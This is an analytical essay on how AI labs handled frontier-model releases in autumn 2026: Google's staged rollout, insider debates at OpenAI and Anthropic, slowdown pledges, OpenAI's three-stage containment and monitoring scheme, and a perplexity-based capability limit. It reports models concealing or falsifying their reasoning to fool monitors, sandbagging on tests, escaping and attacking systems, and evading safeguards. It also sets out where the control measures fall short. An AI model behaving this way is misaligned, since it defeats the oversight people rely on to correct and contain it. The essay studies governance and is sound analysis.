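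Google's restriction was much shorter. AFP reported on 30 September that the company would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for now (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first testers worked mainly on cyber defence, and Google planned to widen access once it was convinced that the model was robust enough (Schenck, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Paying API customers and AI Ultra subscribers would come next, but Kanchwala found no date for a general launch (*Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). That came on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, companies, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

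The defenders therefore got a 13-day head start, compared with about nine weeks between Anthropic's Mythos Preview and its first widely available model of the same class. Defenders can find many flaws and fix some of them in 13 days, but many users take longer than that to install a fix.

Google took precautions besides the pause. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers misuse, independent external testing, monitoring after launch, and the possibility that the model had recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them. It also describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind.

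### The options inside the laboratories

Both September decisions concerned a single model. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that the same doubt now extended to whole generations of models. OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it to satisfy whoever was monitoring them.

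The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. Mills does not say how many favoured each option, and alarmed employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The article is therefore better evidence that the debate exists than of how dangerous the models are. The concern has some support, because neither company disputed it in the replies Mills printed.

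One option is to keep all future frontier models inside the companies. The public could still benefit from them, because a company can publish a model's output without releasing the model. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and other mathematicians can check the proof without trusting its author. But few useful outputs are so easy to check. A large program or a treatment plan may contain a mistake that nobody notices for months. The designers of oracles faced the same difficulty.

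Anthropic's spokesperson made a more basic objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. METR had argued this in 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face by a model that OpenAI never intended to release had since provided an example.

Some people prefer to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell narrower products built on them, for business, science or mathematics. This would also preserve some of the income that pays for the research. How much safety it adds depends on how narrow the product can be made. A mathematics service could accept a formally stated problem and return only a proof that a computer had checked, which would give the model very little opportunity to do harm. But an office assistant needs the office's files, email and passwords to be useful,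 so selling it as a narrow product would restrict the model only slightly.

Other insiders doubt that a technical solution to the control problem is within reach, and say the companies should stop training new models entirely. OpenAI's spokesperson answered only that the company had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

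### The argument from concentrated power

One objection to withholding a model is that it leaves the model's abilities with whoever runs the company. Sam Altman raised it in an interview with Politico published on 4 October. He said he understood people who think AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and share out the benefits, but he called that "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Wheatley, *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, 2026).

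Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and people's freedom to use it. He would not give these up even for a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do orders of magnitude more good than harm. He made an exception for the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control over AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*).

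The argument is sound for harms that are individually small and recoverable. The postal service, for example, stays open even though some letters are fraudulent. But the argument is weak because it depends so heavily on where the exception begins. Altman treated major hacks as acceptable, but a large enough attack on hospitals or power stations would count as severe harm under OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework. The people harmed by such an attack may also not be the ones who benefited.

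OpenAI had made the positive case for access before the summer's incidents. Its public policy agenda, published in June, lists "Democratization" first among the company's five principles and places education and AI literacy under resilience (OpenAI, 2026). The two ideas support each other, because people who use AI every day can judge claims about it and are harder to frighten or fool than people who have only heard about it from the companies. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that competition between companies gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

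However, a company still controls a model that a billion people use through its servers. Releasing the weights for download would give users that control, but Altman was not proposing this for OpenAI's strongest models. If Mills's sources are right about how far ahead the internal models are, even a generous release policy gives the public something much weaker than what the company keeps. Wide access probably does spread wealth and knowledge. It does less to spread power, and that effect depends on having several competing suppliers.

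Altman used the single laboratory to illustrate how far his views were from those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic told Politico that the rules it proposes would apply only to frontier models, the most advanced systems. Its conduct doesn't fit Altman's description well either, since it has sold strong models to the general public since 2023 and widely released a Mythos-class model in June. Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman backed the call the same day.

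### Slowing down or stopping

Anthropic's own statements that autumn were mostly about pace and what happens before release. On 30 November Amodei published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. His main worry was that models might soon be able to build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Amodei's announcement that Anthropic would postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this.

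Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This addresses Apollo's fear that a misaligned model could pass its aims on to its successor before anyone noticed. The wait would slow development modestly. If a developer produced a new generation every ten weeks, adding two weeks to each cycle would reduce the number of generations in a year from 5.2 to 4.3. The delay would reveal nothing unless the company used it to examine the model. Thorough audits during that time might catch a model that had learned to tamper with tests.

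Both measures apply before any customer sees the model, so Anthropic's position is hard to place on a scale from secrecy to openness. Its position is chiefly that the dangerous period begins early and that a decision about public release comes too late to be the main safeguard.

People who want development halted can accept all of this and argue that the next model should not be built. If researchers cannot control the strongest models even in internal tests, keeping the next one private does not make it safe. If releasing it is also unsafe, the developer has no safe option once it exists. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", after which many current safety methods would stop working. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection about the first critical try, but it now comes from people who work with the models.

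The argument is strong if its premise is true, but weaker if control is merely immature. OpenAI and Anthropic have repaired particular faults by studying the models that had them, and a halt would leave researchers only existing models to study. That might be enough for some years, since those models are poorly understood. If only one company halted, its competitors could continue, and thieves could still steal existing models. Baronchelli instead wanted companies to slow deployment while risks remain unaddressed, but to continue the research needed to understand those risks. However, the summer's incidents began in research rather than deployment.

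### From the sandbox to the public in three stages

On 18 November OpenAI published its own answer, a scheme that ties each model's freedom to the evidence about its behaviour. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes it in detail. OpenAI combines four kinds of protection: the model's own alignment, barriers around it, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. If one fails, another should limit the damage or alert someone. The balance between them changes as the model moves from training towards wider use.

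| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers who train and test it | An isolated environment without live internet access | Barriers and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees doing their ordinary work | The internet, staff messages, source code and internal systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public use | Customers, some of them hostile | A much wider variety of tasks and settings | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

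OpenAI is strictest during research because it does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The model hasn't finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Research also involves unusually large experiments, such as one in which 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. OpenAI therefore surrounds the model with a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network boundary, one inside another, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

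A central system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it does not depend on each researcher having written a stop function. If Control Room itself becomes unavailable, the output of frontier research models stops too, as it should. But 35 seconds is a fairly long time for a large group of agents. If 10,000 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions before the last one stopped. The 35 seconds also begin only when someone gives the instruction. In September, staff took about two and a half hours to stop an escaped agent that the monitors had noticed within 15 minutes. A faster switch shortens only the part of such a delay that comes after the decision to stop the agent.

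The second step, when a model leaves the research environment, is probably the riskiest. The model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code before any customer has used it, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Before allowing this, the company tests the model's alignment and checks whether monitors can detect its unsafe actions, partly by replaying records of earlier work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When employees use the model in Codex, a second system normally flags risky actions and returns them for a decision. OpenAI still monitors everything the model does, especially for secrets leaving the company.

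Before a public release, OpenAI runs further safety tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside organisations also test its most capable models. After release, the company looks for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal an attack split into innocent-looking requests. It reserves some abilities for vetted users through two programmes, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, had argued that defenders have a brief window to repair systems before strong offensive abilities become widely available.

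Under this scheme, the same model is trained in a sealed environment and may later become a mass-market product. Employees use a new model first, and OpenAI considers the faults they find when deciding whether to release it. Internal use thus replaces some of the testing that the public used to do through iterative deployment. Employees will miss some faults, because a few thousand engineers are a poor sample of the people who talk to ChatGPT about their marriages or their medication, so the company still has something to learn from release.

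The scheme depends on the quality of the evidence used to move a model from one stage to the next. OpenAI assumes at the start that it cannot rely on the model's alignment, but by the end it relies on alignment heavily. If a model behaved well in research because it suspected a test, OpenAI would mistakenly trust it in settings with weaker barriers. Most of the people who judge the evidence also answer to OpenAI. An internal safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, but no outsider can refuse a model permission to advance. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI does not claim that its barriers are unbreakable, and it accepts that demanding stronger evidence will slow releases.

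### A shared limit on capability

Reviewing each finished model does not limit how powerful the next one may be. OpenAI proposed such a limit on 30 November, in the same post that praised competition. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. They suggested that AI's intelligence relative to people should be limited, with limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a laboratory should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

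Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). People who cannot follow a system's reasons can't really decide whether to accept its advice, even if the system is aligned. Altman and Brockman wanted all laboratories to adopt the same limits so that the cautious ones would not fall behind. They wrote that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

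Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a limit that rises only on proof of safety can still constrain laboratories. But someone would have to check that proof, and OpenAI had not yet said who would do so.

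The limits also need a scale. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For example, if the model gave the four tokens of a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. Roughly, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

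Perplexity is useful here because it is a single number, takes little compute to calculate, and tends to improve smoothly as developers train larger models on more text. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. Laboratories would still have to agree on details, such as whether to score by token or by character. If two models give a passage the same probability of 2^(−200), but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 50, their perplexities per token are 4 and 16. Scoring by character would remove that difference. A harder problem is that perplexity allows comparisons between models but doesn't show how far any of them is ahead of people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit.

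Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes a model capable, so a limit on it would be easy to get around. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, which lowers perplexity directly. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to complete tasks, and can make it a far better programmer or hacker without making it better at predicting the next word of a novel. A laboratory that had reached the limit could therefore keep the same pretrained model and use its extra computing power for reinforcement learning, and the model's perplexity would barely change. The laboratory would also rely more on the kind of training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles, which Mills's sources already blame for models that cheat and evade safeguards.

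Altman and Brockman also suggested in OpenAI's post that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This idea might withstand the objection, and it is closer to the real concern. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI already assesses how easily models can be monitored, both during training and before release, and counts a model that writes down its intention to cheat as easier to monitor than one that doesn't. But this assessment helps only while models keep writing such things down. If the most advanced models do hide their reasoning, as Mills's sources say, a model could cross the threshold that matters most to OpenAI without any improvement in its perplexity.
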